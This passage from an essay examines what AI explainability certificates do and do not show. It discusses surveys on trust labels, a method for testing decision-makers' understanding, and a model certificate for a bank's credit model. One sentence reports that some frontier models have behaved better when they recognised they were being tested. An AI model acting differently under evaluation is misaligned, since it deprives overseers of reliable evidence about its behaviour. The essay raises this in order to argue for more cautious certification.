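For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A certification label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but that worries about model performance were harder to address. The extra trust may have been justified, because a certified system may be better. The study measured how people felt about the label but did not measure what they thought it proved.

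None of these experiments tests the full inference from "certified as explainable" to "predictable", and no published study seems to. It would be fairly easy to run one. Researchers could describe the same credit model to three groups, telling the first that the model has an explainability certificate, the second that its maker has a management certificate, and the third nothing about certification. They could then ask each group whether experts know how the model works, and how confident they are that the bank could predict its decision on an unusual applicant. If the first two groups were more confident than the third, the certificate would have misled them, because the model is the same.

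Annex C of ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of TS 6254, on concerns and limitations, covers some of these problems. It has headings for four difficulties that it connects with human bias:

- confirmation bias
- over-interpretation
- "Abhor a vacuum", presumably the urge to fill gaps in an explanation with invented reasons
- misinterpretation

Other headings cover security and privacy, trust, information overload, and excessive persuasion, including how persuasion interacts with people's expertise. These fit the experiments well. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied persuasion, and the formula for pricing flats seems to have overloaded the people who used it. But the annex is informative, not mandatory, so a company can follow TS 6254 without checking whether its own customers have any of these problems.

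### What understanding would require

If meeting an explainability requirement doesn't amount to understanding, we need a definition of what does. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives a useful one in her 2017 book *True Enough*. She says that to understand a topic is to be committed to "a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information" about it. The information must be grounded in fact, respond to evidence, and allow the person to draw conclusions that go beyond it, to argue, and perhaps to act.

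*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) applies this definition to engineering. Understanding includes grasp, the ability to use what one knows rather than only repeat it. A bank manager who can recite that "the model weighs debt against income" lacks this grasp unless she can also work out what the model will probably do when an applicant's income doubles.

Elgin doesn't require every part of an account to be literally true. She calls some simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" because they reveal something that a fully detailed account would hide. The 40 per cent rule could be one. The rule isn't written anywhere in the network, but if the network's decisions follow it closely for people with ordinary incomes, it is true enough for a loan officer who deals with them, though not for someone deciding whether to offer loans to students. A company could, however, excuse any inaccurate explanation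 as "true enough". To prevent this, the company would have to state what the simplification is for, and where it stops working, before anyone relies on it.

An account also has to connect with reality. Bloomfield warns that without this connection, even a perfectly coherent account can be a delusion. Elgin explains the connection with fabric swatches. A swatch has a certain colour and stands for fabric of that colour. A test result can work the same way if the test has the property it is supposed to represent. The sentence about Mary and John is a fair sample of sentences about giving things to people, but a poor sample of credit decisions.

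### Testing the person who decides

Bloomfield warns that when AI tools write the documents, reviewers may mistake fluency for understanding and find out how little they know only when someone asks them to explain. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, published a method for detecting this lack of understanding earlier.

The method requires two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, sets out why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It has to identify the felicitous falsehoods in the safety case and argue that each is true enough. The second, the Personal Understanding Statement, comes from the person who will make the decision. She has to show that she grasps the decision, the alternatives to it, the system in its setting and the argument for its safety. For each, she demonstrates five abilities. For a head of lending who is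 considering a credit model, the tests might be:

| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace the claim that debt drives most refusals back to the evidence for it |
| Explain | Describe in her own words how the model treats debt |
| Predict | Before running the model, say what it will do with an applicant who earns €150,000 and owes €40,000 |
| Challenge | Find the flaw in a plausible AI-written summary of the test results |
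| Revise | Say how the case for using the model would have to change if lenders stopped reporting one type of debt |

She can rely on a specialist's understanding of the network, as long as she says so and gives good grounds for trusting it. She also lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. She may not know how the software calculates Shapley values, but if she needs only the results, she can record the gap and move on. If a third of her customers are self-employed and she doesn't know whether the model works for them, she has to find out or decide against using it.

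Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code. Four people played the roles of experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks. They couldn't make a good case for using the model as planned, so they changed the company's decision from approving the AI to investing in better controls and more evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on themselves.

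This is encouraging but weak evidence. The people who tried the method included its designers, the company was fictional, and the team devised tests of understanding but didn't give them to anyone. The method also leaves open how far reliance on others can go. A chief executive may trust a technical director, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues ask what would justify the chief executive's trust in such a chain, but don't have an answer yet.

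### The reply that engineers certify what they only partly understand

An engineer might object that this asks too much, and that if trials are enough for a drug, they should be enough for a credit model. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. Regulators still approve drugs on the strength of trials when their mechanisms are uncertain.

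For many credit models, they may well be enough. If next year's applicants resemble last year's, a bank can predict how the model will perform by testing it on past cases, whatever happens inside the network. The fourth statement in the inference can be true even if the third is false. Elgin's account also partly supports the engineer, because it allows that people can understand something well enough for one purpose without understanding all of it.

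But a drug's approval covers a stated dose for a stated condition, and few patients would take it as proof that scientists know how the drug works. The objection therefore supports certificates that report tested performance within stated limits, but not reading them as evidence of understanding.

The comparison with medicines is also weaker for frontier models, because some models have behaved better when they recognised a test, whereas aspirin doesn't act differently in a trial. A certificate that reports only test results should therefore give less confidence about what such a model will do in new situations.

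### What a certificate should state

A certificate could prevent much of the confusion by stating which parts of the inference someone has actually checked. For the bank's credit model, with invented results, it might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Version 4.1 of the credit model. The certifier did not assess the company's management. |
| Requirement | Refusal letters name the factors that lowered the score most |
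| Audience | 172 of 200 applicants correctly identified the main reason in a sample letter |
| Truth of the explanations | The certifier checked 500 letters against the model and found 6 wrong |
| Claims about the mechanism | None tested |
| Range | Applicants with incomes between €15,000 and €200,000 |
| Conditions of use | A loan officer reviews every refusal |
| Known gaps | Nobody has established how the network combines debt and income |
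| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the company retrains the model |

If the company did make a claim about the mechanism, the certificate should describe the experiment behind it and report how many defensible analyses gave the same result, as Mahale proposes.

The conditions of use matter because a buyer gets the model without the environment in which its maker tested it. In the robotics trial, the team could make little use of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini, partly because the case assumed oversight that existed inside Google. The case also covered only severe harm, which its reviewers had taken to mean more than $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers state such assumptions, as makers of safety-critical components do in other industries.

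Few applicants would read a table like this, and a logo has room for perhaps two lines, such as "Tested: applicants can identify the main reasons for a refusal" and "Not tested: how the model works inside". Before issuing the logo, the certifier could show it to a few hundred people and ask whether they think experts understand the model. If most said yes, the second line would need rewriting.
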